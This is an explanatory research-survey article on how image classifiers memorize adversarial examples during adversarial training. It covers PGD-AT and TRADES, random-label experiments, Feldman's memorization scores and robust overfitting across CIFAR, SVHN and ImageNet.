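# Memorization of adversarial examples during adversarial training

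## What does it mean to memorize an adversarial example?

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model harder to fool. Most work on it concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take a picture and output a label such as "cat" or "truck". During training, an attack algorithm slightly alters each picture to provoke a mistake, and the network learns from the altered picture with the correct label. Networks trained this way withstand attacks far better than ordinary ones, but they do much better on attacked versions of their own training pictures than on attacked versions of new pictures. One explanation is that they partly memorize the attacked training pictures, but researchers in this field use "memorize" in at least three different senses.

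### Adversarial examples and how to make them

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) reported that a hardly perceptible change to an image, chosen to raise a deep network's error, could cause the network to misclassify it. The same change could cause a second network, trained on a different subset of the data, to misclassify the image too. An input altered this way is called an adversarial example.

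The definition of an adversarial example has to limit how much the picture can change, because pasting a truck over a cat would also make a classifier output "truck". This limit is called the perturbation budget, ε, and it usually applies to each pixel value separately. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, which means that each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, can change by at most 8. The permitted alterations of a picture form a small box centred on it, called its perturbation region.

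*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced a cheap way to search that region. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss (the number that measures how wrong the network's output is) with respect to the pixels, and moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, does the same thing in small repeated steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

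Here θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct label, α for the step size and 𝒮 for the set of permitted perturbations. The projection Π moves any point outside the permitted region to the nearest point inside it.

Suppose a picture has two grey pixels with values (120, 80) and the label "cat", and PGD has a budget of 8 and a step of 2. The classifier computes a score s = x₁ − 2x₂ + 50 and predicts "cat" whenever s is positive. Here s = 10, so the prediction is correct, and the logistic loss, log(1 + e^−s), is only about 0.00005. The gradient is also tiny, about (−0.00005, +0.00009), but PGD uses only its signs, (−1, +1). The first step leads to (118, 82), where s = 4 and the prediction is still "cat". The second leads to (116, 84), where s = −2, so the picture is now an adversarial example. Two more steps reach (112, 88), a corner of the allowed region, where s = −14 and the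 loss is about 14. A fifth step would go to (110, 90), which exceeds the budget, so the projection returns the picture to (112, 88). Because this score is linear, a single step of 8 would have reached the same corner. In a deep network the gradient changes from point to point, which is why small steps help.

### Two ways of training against the attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula:

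$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the permitted perturbation δ with the highest loss, and in the outer minimization, the trainer chooses weights that make even that loss low. PGD-AT is adversarial training that uses PGD for the inner maximization and then directly minimizes the loss on the resulting examples. In the two-pixel case, it would compute the network's loss at (112, 88) with the label "cat" and adjust the weights to reduce it.

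If the whole expression were close to zero, no permitted attack could succeed. But the expectation is over 𝒟, the entire distribution of pictures, and a trainer has only a finite sample from it, so the trainer minimizes the average over the training pictures instead. A model can lower that average through memorization, so a low value does not guarantee a low value for any other picture.

TRADES, the other standard method, comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split the error under attack into the error on unaltered inputs and a "boundary error", the share of inputs which the network classifies correctly but which lie so near its decision boundary that a permitted perturbation can push them across. The objective has a term for each. In the notation of Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization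 in Adversarial Training*, it reads:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big\{ L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \beta \cdot \max_{x_i' \in \mathcal{S}(x_i)} D\big(f_\theta(x_i)\,\|\,f_\theta(x_i')\big) \Big\}$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean picture. The second penalizes the network for changing its prediction under attack, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D to measure how far apart the two sets of predicted probabilities are. The label y appears only in the first term, so TRADES trains the network to predict the label on the clean picture and to match that prediction on the attacked one. PGD-AT instead trains the network to predict the label directly from the attacked picture.

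The weight β controls the trade-off between the two aims. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly, fell from 91.31% to 81.72%. Robust accuracy, the share that it still classifies correctly under a specified attack, rose from 26.53% to 50.64%.

Robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it. One of their larger TRADES networks scored 56.61% against a 20-step PGD attack and 81.24% against another well-known attack, so a robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the network's accuracy against the worst perturbation in the region. Recent models also fall short of 100%. Among the robust CIFAR-10 models in *VanillaBench* (2026), robust accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, ranged from 27% to 64%, with clean accuracy between 82% and 94%.

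The robust generalization gap is robust accuracy on the training data minus robust accuracy on the test data. *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training* (Xu, Liu et al., 2021) reports results for PGD-AT on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes with 500 training images each. A ResNet18, a mid-sized network, reached 85% robust accuracy on the training set and 22% on the test set, a gap of 63 percentage points. A larger network scored 14 points higher on the training set, at 99%, but only 2 points higher on the test set, at 24%.

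### Robust and non-robust features

What ought adversarial training to teach instead? The usual answer comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They treat a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one, and they let the label y be −1 or +1. A feature is ρ-useful if it correlates with the label:

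$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

It is γ-robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

Suppose one feature has a correlation of 0.6 with the correct label, and an attacker can shift its value by 0.1. The worst case is 0.5, so the feature is robust. Another feature has a correlation of 0.3, but an attacker can shift it by 0.5. The worst case is −0.2, so under attack the feature points to the wrong class. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between the two features, since both lower the loss. The min-max objective discourages use of the second, because relying on it raises the loss on every attacked example.

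Ilyas and colleagues' best-known experiment supports the idea that such brittle features are real regularities in the data. They perturbed each training image until an ordinary network misclassified it, then relabeled it with the class the network predicted. Every new label looked wrong to a person, but a fresh network trained on these images did well on the unaltered test images, so the perturbations must have carried information that holds for real images.

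This account has limits. Its authors acknowledge that their formal definition would also count mixtures of robust and useless features as useful non-robust features, though they argue that the experiment rules such mixtures out. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are, arguing that if they were as good as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", which are examples that exploit a blind spot in one set of weights and involve no feature of the data. The distinction between robust and non-robust features still helps describe what a network could learn instead of memorizing, but it probably does not cover every adversarial example.

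### Three things called memorization

In *Memorization in deep learning*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed definitions of memorization and found that none was widely adopted. They complain that many papers use "memorization" to mean only "fitting" or "learning".

The oldest usage of "memorize" in this literature comes from experiments with random labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every CIFAR-10 label with a random one and trained standard networks without any attack. An Inception network fitted 100% of the training labels and scored 9.78% on the test set, which is chance for ten classes. On ImageNet, with about a million pictures and a thousand classes, a network fitted 95.20% of the random labels without any retuning. Training took only a small constant factor longer than on true labels. Random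 labels have no pattern to find, so the network has memorized whatever it fits. The experiment shows what a network can do when it has no alternative, but much less about what the same network does with true labels. Dong and colleagues later repeated it with adversarial training, where the outcome depends on the training method.

A second usage applies to single examples and works with true labels. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined the memorization score of example i in a dataset S as a difference between two probabilities:

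$$\mathrm{score}(i) = P\big(h_{\text{with } i} \text{ labels } x_i \text{ correctly}\big) - P\big(h_{\text{without } i} \text{ labels } x_i \text{ correctly}\big)$$

The first network, h with i, is trained on all of S, and the second on S without that one example. The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training. Suppose 98% of networks label one picture of a bee correctly when it is in the training set, and 23% do when it is not. The picture's score is then 0.75. A more typical picture of a bee might have rates of 99% and 97%, giving a score of 0.02, because networks can learn its label from the other bee pictures. With ten classes and random labels, the second probability is about 0.1 for every picture, so the scores are all about 0.9 if the network fits every label.

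Computing the score by removing one picture at a time would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained 4,000 networks on random 70% portions of CIFAR-100 and compared the networks that had each picture with those that did not. Of the 50,000 training pictures, 18,099 scored at least 0.25, their threshold for significant memorization. Researchers still use these published scores as a reference. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) checks a measure that requires less computation against them. Xu and colleagues also use them, calling a training picture atypical if its score exceeds 0.15, as about 40% of CIFAR-100 does. The scores come from ordinary training, even when they are used in studies of adversarial training.

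The remaining usage, robust memorization, belongs to the adversarial setting. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, say that a classifier f robustly memorizes a dataset if

$$f(x') = y_i \quad \text{for every training example } (x_i, y_i) \text{ and every } x' \text{ within distance } \mu \text{ of } x_i$$

With μ = 0 this is ordinary fitting. The radius must stay below half the smallest distance between two differently labelled examples, or their regions could overlap and f would need to give two labels to the same input. The definition places no condition on what f does outside these regions, and Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, use this freedom to construct a classifier. They start from an ordinary classifier that is accurate on clean inputs but easy to fool. If an input lies within the attack budget of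 a training picture, the new classifier returns that picture's label, and otherwise it returns the ordinary classifier's answer. It classifies every attacked training picture correctly and stays accurate on clean test pictures, but on attacked test pictures it is about as fragile as the original. Trained networks are not assumed to have this exact form, but adversarial training produces roughly the same pattern of error rates (low on clean test data, low on attacked training data, high on attacked test data).

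The memorization score can miss this kind of storage completely. A typical bee that the ordinary classifier would have labelled correctly anyway has a score near zero, even though the lookup table has stored its whole region. Detecting this storage would require changing the event in Feldman's formula from "h labels xᵢ correctly" to "h labels everything in the region around xᵢ correctly".

Averaged over the dataset, the first probability in the formula is training accuracy and the second is accuracy on left-out pictures, so Feldman can show that the average score equals the generalization gap in expectation. The same arithmetic applies to accuracy under attack. On this reading, the ResNet18's 63-point gap is an average robust memorization score of about 0.63. A large robust generalization gap therefore cannot serve as independent evidence that memorization caused the trouble. A causal claim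 needs more specific evidence, such as which examples the network memorizes, or what happens when someone stops it from memorizing them.

### Why memorizing can be necessary

Feldman argued that memorization is often the best available strategy, at least for clean accuracy, so it isn't necessarily a malfunction.

A class such as "bird" covers many species, seen from many angles and in many settings. A few of these subpopulations are common, but most are rare, and in a training set of n pictures some will appear exactly once. Such a singleton may come from an atypical subpopulation with a frequency of around 1/n. In that case, the test data will contain more pictures like it, and fitting its label improves accuracy on them. Or it may be an outlier from a subpopulation so rare that fitting it barely improves accuracy. A learner can't tell from one picture which case it has, so if it doesn't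 memorize singletons, it loses the accuracy that fitting the useful ones would have added.

In Feldman's model the cost of declining has an exact form:

$$\mathrm{error} \;\ge\; \mathrm{optimum} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{number of singletons the learner gets wrong}]$$

The factor τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appears exactly once in the sample. If frequencies follow Zipf's law, where the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i, and there are 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 samples, τ₁ is about 0.47/n. About 17% of the samples are singletons, meaning that no other sample comes from the same subpopulation. A learner that does not fit them has an error about 7 percentage points above the optimum, which is about 15% for ten classes. The learner should fit a singleton whenever its label is probably right, so it will sometimes fit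 a mislabelled picture.

Feldman and Zhang looked for the effect in real data and found 1,015 pairs in CIFAR-100 in which one memorized training picture noticeably raised accuracy on one test picture of the same class. Removing the training pictures in those pairs lowered overall test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test pictures involved, accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. This is good evidence that some memorization improves accuracy on new pictures, although the strongest pairs were almost always near-duplicates or photos from the same series because of how the dataset was collected. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), accepts the theory but questions how far its assumptions apply to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*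 (2025) goes further than Feldman, suggesting that memorizing rare cases also helps a model with new combinations of them.

All of this concerns clean labels and relies on what Feldman calls coupling, the assumption that a network that fits one member of a rare subpopulation will tend to classify the other members correctly too. Accuracy under attack requires a stronger assumption, that being right throughout the region around one picture would also make the network right throughout the regions around other pictures in the same subpopulation. Li and Li's lookup table has no such coupling, because storing one region doesn't change the answer at any point outside it.

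## Can a network fit adversarial examples with random labels?

To fit random labels on CIFAR-10, an ordinary network has to output the assigned label at each of 50,000 points. To fit adversarial examples with a perturbation budget of 8/255, it has to output that label throughout a 3,072-dimensional box around each point, and two randomly chosen boxes have different labels nine times out of ten. Dong and colleagues found that a deep network can do this with one of the two standard training methods but not with the other.

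### The experiment

They trained wide residual networks with 28 layers (WRN-28-10) on CIFAR-10 and on a copy in which every training picture had a label drawn at random from the ten classes. They used both PGD-AT and TRADES (β = 6) on each dataset. The attack took ten steps of 2/255 within the budget of 8/255.

With true labels, both methods reached almost 100% clean and robust training accuracy. With random labels, TRADES still reached almost 100%, but PGD-AT failed to converge. The table shows the results for TRADES with and without three common regularizers: data augmentation (random crops and mirror images), weight decay (pulling the weights towards zero) and dropout (switching off random units during training).

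| Labels | Regularizers | Clean training accuracy | Robust training accuracy | Clean test accuracy | Robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | None | 99.73% | 99.65% | 77.53% | 37.47% |
| True | Augmentation | 99.57% | 97.03% | 82.91% | 45.37% |
| True | Augmentation, weight decay | 99.50% | 97.28% | 84.26% | 49.16% |
| Random | None | 99.80% | 99.55% | 9.79% | 0.15% |
| Random | Weight decay | 99.84% | 99.53% | 10.13% | 0.23% |
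| Random | Dropout | 99.15% | 92.23% | 9.04% | 0.17% |
| Random | Augmentation | 99.36% | 86.10% | 9.71% | 0.24% |
| Random | Weight decay, dropout | 99.38% | 81.57% | 9.54% | 0.19% |
| Random | Augmentation, weight decay | 99.25% | 69.62% | 9.67% | 0.24% |

Without regularizers, the two networks have almost the same robust training accuracy, 99.65% and 99.55%. The random-label network has a robust generalization gap of 99.40 points, which corresponds to an average robust memorization score of about 0.99.

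The contrast between PGD-AT and TRADES also appeared on CIFAR-100 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, though TRADES did not reach 100% on SVHN. It appeared with two other architectures as well, though the smaller one needed more training. The contrast also appeared under an ℓ2 budget, which limits the overall size of the alteration instead of the change to each pixel value.

The 99.55% comes from a ten-step PGD attack, so it is an upper bound on the share of training images that the network robustly memorized. The experiment also tests only particular networks, so bounds on how large a network has to be must come from theory.

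### Why robust accuracy can fall far below chance

Under attack, the random-label network scores 0.15% on the CIFAR-10 test set, much worse than a classifier that ignores the picture. A classifier that answered "cat" for every picture would score 10% with or without an attack, since no perturbation changes its answer.

The random-label network labels 979 of the 10,000 test pictures correctly when they are unaltered, which is about what guessing would give. Under attack, it labels only about 15 correctly. Accuracy can fall this far below chance because the attacker can influence the network's guesses, so chance is the right benchmark only when there is no such influence. The true-label network drops from 7,753 correct to 3,747 under attack, nearly half its original number.

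Training on random labels determines the network's output in the boxes around the training pictures. Between those boxes, the output depends on how the network interpolates among arbitrary labels, and an attack succeeds if the network misclassifies any point in the allowed region around a test picture. If that region held three points with independent random labels, all three would be correct 0.1% of the time, which is already close to the observed figure.

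Newer work on ordinary training supports the view that outputs on test pictures are arbitrary. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 networks from different random starting weights on the same random CIFAR-10 labels. The networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training pictures, but on test pictures they disagreed more as each became more confident. Across starting weights, a test picture was equally likely to receive any label. Networks trained on true labels disagreed little on either set. Attri and Guth did not use attacks, so their result doesn't show how close the boundaries lie to a test picture.

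### Why PGD-AT fails where TRADES succeeds

TRADES can fit the random labels, so PGD-AT's failure to do so cannot be due to a lack of capacity. Dong and colleagues still tried two larger networks, as well as a single-step attack, three optimizers and several learning-rate settings. None of these made PGD-AT converge, so the loss function was the likely cause.

In TRADES, only the clean loss uses the label. During the first 25 epochs (passes through the training set) on random labels, clean training accuracy began to rise while robust accuracy did not. The gradient of the clean loss was then much larger than the gradient of the divergence penalty. This makes sense because an attack can barely change the predictions of a network that gives nearly the same probabilities for every input. Later the penalty's gradient became larger, and the network came to predict each image's memorized label for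 nearby inputs too.

PGD-AT has to fit the whole region from the start. Dong and colleagues wrote the PGD-AT loss as the clean loss plus a remainder, which is the extra loss that the attack causes. Relative to the gradient of the clean loss, the gradient of this remainder was consistently larger than that of the TRADES penalty over the first 1,000 updates.

They then proved a bound on how abruptly PGD-AT's gradient can change. Write J for the loss at the worst permitted perturbation of a picture x. Suppose that moving the input by some distance changes the gradient of the ordinary loss L, taken with respect to the weights, by at most K times that distance. Then for any two settings of the weights, θ₁ and θ₂:

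$$\|\nabla_\theta J(x,y,\theta_1) - \nabla_\theta J(x,y,\theta_2)\| \;\le\; \|\nabla_\theta L(f_{\theta_1}(x),y) - \nabla_\theta L(f_{\theta_2}(x),y)\| + 2\epsilon K$$

The adversarial example lies within ε of the clean image, so its gradient differs from the clean gradient by at most εK. This holds at both θ₁ and θ₂, which gives the 2εK term. When θ₁ and θ₂ are very close, the first term on the right is nearly zero, but 2εK stays the same size. A tiny weight update can therefore change the gradient by a large amount if it moves the worst perturbation to a different part of the region.

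Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, had proved a less general version, and their one-weight example shows the jump in the gradient. The loss is log(1 + e^(θx)), and the clean input is x = 1. At θ = 0 the gradient with respect to θ is x/2. With a budget of ε = 0.6, the attacker can choose any input from 0.4 to 1.6. The input that maximizes the loss is 1.6 when θ is slightly above zero, which gives a gradient of about 0.8, and 0.4 when θ is slightly below zero, which gives about 0.2. The jump of 0.6 equals 2εK, because K is 0.5 at this point.

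With a larger budget of 1.2, the inputs run from −0.2 to 2.2, and the gradients on the two sides of θ = 0 become about 1.1 and −0.1. The loss rises in both directions, so gradient descent settles at θ = 0, where the model gives the same output for every input. Liu and colleagues proved that a large enough budget has this effect on any linear classifier. Their proof does not cover deep networks, but in their experiments large budgets also made it harder for deep networks to move away from their initial weights, and some ended up as constant classifiers.

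In a deep network, the loss can have several peaks within one region. *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2021) points out that the attack may land on a different peak after each update, and argues that this makes the adversarial loss less smooth than the clean loss, especially when the budget applies to each pixel value. Per-pixel budgets can't fully explain why PGD-AT failed on random labels, because it also failed under the ℓ2 budget.

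The theorem gives only an upper bound, so it allows large jumps in the gradient without showing that they happen. It also applies to true labels, which PGD-AT fits without trouble, so it cannot by itself explain the difficulty with random labels. Dong and colleagues derived a bound for TRADES too, 2βεK′, but K′ is a different constant and how it compares with K is unknown. The evidence that PGD-AT is less stable than TRADES therefore comes from measurements. When they moved the initial weights a short way in a random direction and generated new attacks, PGD-AT's gradient changed abruptly, while the gradients of TRADES and of the clean loss changed more gradually. PGD-AT's gradients on the same data also pointed in less similar directions from one epoch to the next.

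A further experiment suggests why instability does more damage when the labels are random. PGD-AT also fails when 80% of the labels are random and the rest are correct. In ordinary training on such data, correctly labelled pictures at first produced larger gradients than mislabelled ones, so the network could learn from them. Under PGD-AT the two groups produced gradients of almost the same size, and Dong and colleagues think that the mislabelled pictures kept the network from learning from the correctly labelled ones. True labels presumably make pictures of the same class push the weights in a shared direction, which can survive a lot of noise, whereas fully random labels provide no shared direction.

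If the trouble lies at the start of training, a gentler start should cure it. Dong and colleagues tested this by mixing the clean loss into the objective:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big\{(1-\gamma)\, L(f_\theta(x_i),y_i) + \gamma \max_{x_i'\in\mathcal{S}(x_i)} L(f_\theta(x_i'),y_i)\Big\}$$

Training on random labels converged when γ was raised gradually from 0 to 1. This is the best evidence in the analysis, because at γ = 1 the objective is exactly that of PGD-AT. Weights that fit the random labels therefore exist for PGD-AT, but its training did not find them. Raising γ gradually steadies the early gradients, but it also lets the network memorize each clean image's label before the attack begins. Either change might be enough, so the result does not show that unstable gradients were the reason PGD-AT failed.

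### How far the result extends

Whether a network can fit adversarial examples with random labels depends heavily on the perturbation budget. PGD-AT converged on random labels at 1/255 but not at 2/255 or above. As the budget approaches zero, PGD-AT becomes ordinary training, which fits random labels easily. TRADES still converged on random labels at 16/255. At 32/255, neither method came near 100% robust training accuracy with random or true labels, so this limit isn't specific to random labels. At 64/255, PGD-AT could not converge even with true labels, while TRADES reached training accuracies of about 50%.

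Dong and colleagues write that regularizers "do not significantly affect" the ability to memorize. This holds for clean training accuracy on random labels, which no combination of regularizers brought below 99%. But augmentation with weight decay lowered robust training accuracy on random labels from 99.55% to 69.62%, compared with a drop of only about two points on true labels. These regularizers seem to make it much harder for a network to memorize labels for the whole region around each image, but hardly affect its ability to memorize labels for the images themselves.

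Augmentation probably has this effect because it multiplies the number of regions. A common recipe pads each picture by four pixels on every side, crops it back to its original size and sometimes mirrors it, which allows 162 versions with the same label. If a picture of a cat is labeled correctly, a network that recognizes cats gets most of its versions right anyway. But the network has to memorize a random label separately for each version it doesn't already treat as the same picture. Longer training might raise the 69.62%. That is already far more than a network could get without memorizing, so the finding still holds in a weaker form.

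Regularizers made a clearer difference in a follow-up, in which Dong and colleagues took a network that had memorized random labels and trained it further on true ones. With plain gradient descent, it ended up less accurate on test images than a network trained from fresh weights. With augmentation, weight decay and momentum (which carries part of each update into the next), the two were almost equally accurate, so memorizing random labels need not harm a network permanently.

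### Measures of complexity

Regularizers cannot be the main reason adversarially trained networks generalize, because TRADES still reached 37.47% accuracy on attacked test images when trained with true labels and no regularizers. Theorists often try to explain generalization with a measure of the trained network's complexity, where lower complexity goes with a smaller generalization gap. Networks trained on random labels are a good test of such measures because their gap is as large as it can be, so a useful measure should be higher for them than for networks trained on true labels.

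Dong and colleagues tested four measures, and three of them failed:

- The spectral norm multiplies together the largest factors by which the layers can stretch their inputs, and divides the product by the margin of the network's predictions.
- The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of the layers' weights and also divides by the margin.
- Input curvature is how sharply the loss bends as the picture changes.

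On these measures, networks trained on random labels could be less complex than networks trained on true labels. The spectral norm appears in published bounds on robust generalization, so its failure suggests that those bounds do not account for the difference between learning and memorizing here. The fourth measure was the flatness of the weight loss landscape, or how little the adversarial loss changes when the weights move in a random direction. Dong and colleagues called it "more reliable", although they concluded in their slides that none of the four measures adequately explains robust generalization.

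A larger comparison also casts doubt on flatness. For *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (2023), Kim, Park and colleagues trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10 with true labels, varying eight settings such as architecture and batch size, and got robust generalization gaps from 0 to 70 points. They ranked the networks by each measure and by gap, then compared the two rankings using a coefficient that is 1 for identical order and −1 for reversed order. One standard estimate of sharpness, the opposite of flatness, scored −0.07, and the spectral norm scored −0.13. One flatness measure reached 0.59 when they computed it on attacked pictures, but flatness measures generally did poorly, and sharper solutions sometimes had smaller gaps. They found the size of the input gradient more consistent, at −0.42, meaning that networks with larger gradients tended to have smaller gaps.

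The loss on attacked training pictures scored −0.78, but this mostly restates the fact that networks that fit their training set more closely have larger gaps. None of these networks was trained on random labels, so the study doesn't directly contradict the flatness result. A measure could separate memorizing from learning in the extreme case of random labels and still be a poor guide to networks that do some of both.

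### Does training on true labels use this capacity?

The random-label experiment proves that training can find weights that store arbitrary labels robustly. It doesn't show what training finds when the labels are true, so it can't by itself support Dong and colleagues' later claim that memorized labels cause the loss of test robustness late in training.

The true-label and random-label networks have almost the same robust training accuracy, but on attacked test pictures the true-label network scores 37.47% and the random-label network scores 0.15%. The true-label network must therefore have learned something that carries over to new pictures, and can't have relied on memorization alone. True labels are also easier to fit, at least in ordinary training. According to Attri and Guth's fitted curves, a network needs about 12 passes through CIFAR-10 to reach 95% training accuracy on true labels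 and about 36 on random ones. Random labels also required wider networks as the training set grew, while networks of many widths could fit the true labels.

A network might still memorize part of its data, or store details of individual pictures alongside what it learns. To look for such details, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained an image classifier on ImageNet with true labels. They also gave every picture a random label and trained a single added layer to predict it from the network's internal features, without letting the random labels influence the rest of the network. By the end, the added layer predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly, but it could not fit them from an untrained network's features. So training on true labels makes individual pictures easier to tell apart. The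 classifier doesn't necessarily rely on those details, since penalizing them raised test accuracy by 1.5 points on ImageNet, though it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100.

Lee and Chung (2026) report the most direct test under attack in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*. They trained 60 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with six robust training methods and evaluated each at the epoch with its best robust test accuracy. All 60 misclassified the same 5,217 training images under attack, about a tenth of the training set. They then shuffled the labels of only those images and trained a new network with PGD-AT. It reached nearly 100% robust training accuracy on the shuffled images, and its robust test accuracy followed the same curve as with correct labels. When they instead shuffled the labels of the same number of images that all 60 networks had classified correctly, test performance dropped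 sharply.

For that tenth of the data, correct labels did not measurably improve robustness on new images. This is much stronger evidence than anything in the original experiment that training with true labels uses the capacity to memorize. It also shows that PGD-AT can memorize random labels when most of the other labels are correct and when augmentation and weight decay are used.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with a different method in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training pictures by how often networks misclassified them during training. Random labels on the 5,000 hardest pictures barely changed robust test accuracy, while random labels on the 5,000 easiest lowered it. A network trained on the hardest 5,000 reached up to 100% robust accuracy on them, and a network trained without them scored 0%. Part of that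 gap exists because they selected pictures that networks often misclassified.

A network trained with PGD on only the 10,000 hardest pictures, with correct labels, scored 19.92% on clean test pictures and 8.68% under attack. The score under attack is again worse than answering "cat" every time. Training the same way on the 10,000 easiest pictures gave 61.63% and 39.56%. Ordinary training on the hardest 10,000 gave 77.60% clean accuracy, so those pictures contain patterns that hold for new pictures, but adversarial training could hardly use those patterns.

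In Lee and Chung's experiments, random labels on the 5,000 hardest pictures lowered clean test accuracy, so the correct labels had taught the network something about unaltered pictures. Their conclusion that fitting such pictures is "practically equivalent to fitting random noise" therefore holds only for accuracy under attack.

Other evidence suggests that adversarial training memorizes less than ordinary training does. In *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), a normally trained ResNet-50 correctly classified 99.98% of its clean training pictures. Training with an ℓ2 attack of budget 1.0 reduced this to 86.03%, and reduced clean test accuracy from 95.25% to 81.62%. The paper's explanation is that robust training avoids memorizing some mislabelled pictures. It also shows pairs of training and test pictures that the ordinary network got right and the robust one got wrong, as Feldman's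 theory predicts when a network does not memorize rare cases. The literature has not settled on one view. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* repeats the claim that adversarial training leaves out samples that are hard to memorize, but also reports that adversarially trained models tend to memorize more of their training samples than ordinary ones.

Both claims could be true of the same network at different times. Every network still misclassified Lee and Chung's 5,217 pictures at its most robust point, but a network trained for the full 200 epochs fitted nearly all of them, even with shuffled labels. Dong and colleagues saw the same order when they randomized only some of the labels, with test accuracy peaking before the network fitted the wrong labels.

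## What happens late in adversarial training?

On CIFAR-10, a network in adversarial training is usually most robust a little after the halfway point. If training continues, the network gets better at classifying attacked versions of its training images and worse at attacked versions of new ones. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found this decline on four datasets and named it robust overfitting.

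### The learning curve on CIFAR-10

Rice and colleagues ran PGD-AT for 200 epochs, with the same architecture and attack settings as Dong and colleagues' random-label experiment. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, started at 0.1 and fell by a factor of 10 at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. They report robust error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy.

During the first 100 epochs, robust error fell on both the training and test pictures. It fell sharply when the learning rate dropped, and robust test error reached its lowest value, 43.2%, shortly afterwards. Robust training error then kept falling, while robust test error rose and ended at 51.4%. Under attack, the final network classified about 820 fewer of the 10,000 test pictures correctly than the network saved shortly after epoch 100.

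The same network's clean error, measured on unaltered test pictures, fell slightly from 13.9% to 13.4%. But its boundary error, the share of test pictures that it labelled correctly until an attacker altered them, rose from 29.3% to 38.0%, which clean accuracy alone would not have shown.

In ordinary training, test error usually keeps falling or levels off, even after the network has fitted every training label. Practitioners therefore train for as long as they can, and the last saved network tends to be the best. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, ran the same CIFAR-10 set-up with and without attacks. The features the network relied on hardly changed between epochs 150 and 200 in the run without attacks, but changed a great deal between the most robust epoch and the last in the run with them.

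### Other datasets, budgets and training methods

The table gives Rice and colleagues' results for PGD-AT. Each arrow runs from the value at the epoch with the lowest robust test error to the average over the last five epochs. The per-pixel budget is 8/255, except on ImageNet, where it is 4/255. The ℓ2 budget is 128/255 on the three smaller datasets.

| Dataset | Type of budget | Robust test error | Rise in points | Clean test error |
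|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Per pixel | 39.0% → 45.6% | 6.6 | 10.2% → 10.0% |
| SVHN | ℓ2 | 25.2% → 26.4% | 1.2 | 7.2% → 7.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Per pixel | 43.2% → 51.4% | 8.2 | 13.9% → 13.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 28.4% → 31.1% | 2.7 | 11.3% → 11.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Per pixel | 71.9% → 78.6% | 6.7 | 47.3% → 45.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2 | 56.8% → 62.5% | 5.7 | 37.5% → 39.9% |
| ImageNet | Per pixel | 62.7% → 85.5% | 22.8 | 37.0% → 50.5% |
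| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 63.0% → 94.8% | 31.8 | 40.1% → 63.2% |

The ImageNet rows are the weakest evidence, although they look the most dramatic. Rice and colleagues took robust models that other researchers had released and trained them further at a low learning rate. The per-pixel model's robust error fell from 66.4% to 62.7% before rising, and its final error fluctuated by about nine points. Clean error also rose steeply, so these networks were deteriorating more generally than the CIFAR-10 network did. The paper also gives three different values for the ℓ2 budget on ImageNet (76/255, 128/255 and 3), and only 3 fits well with the attack's step size of 0.5.

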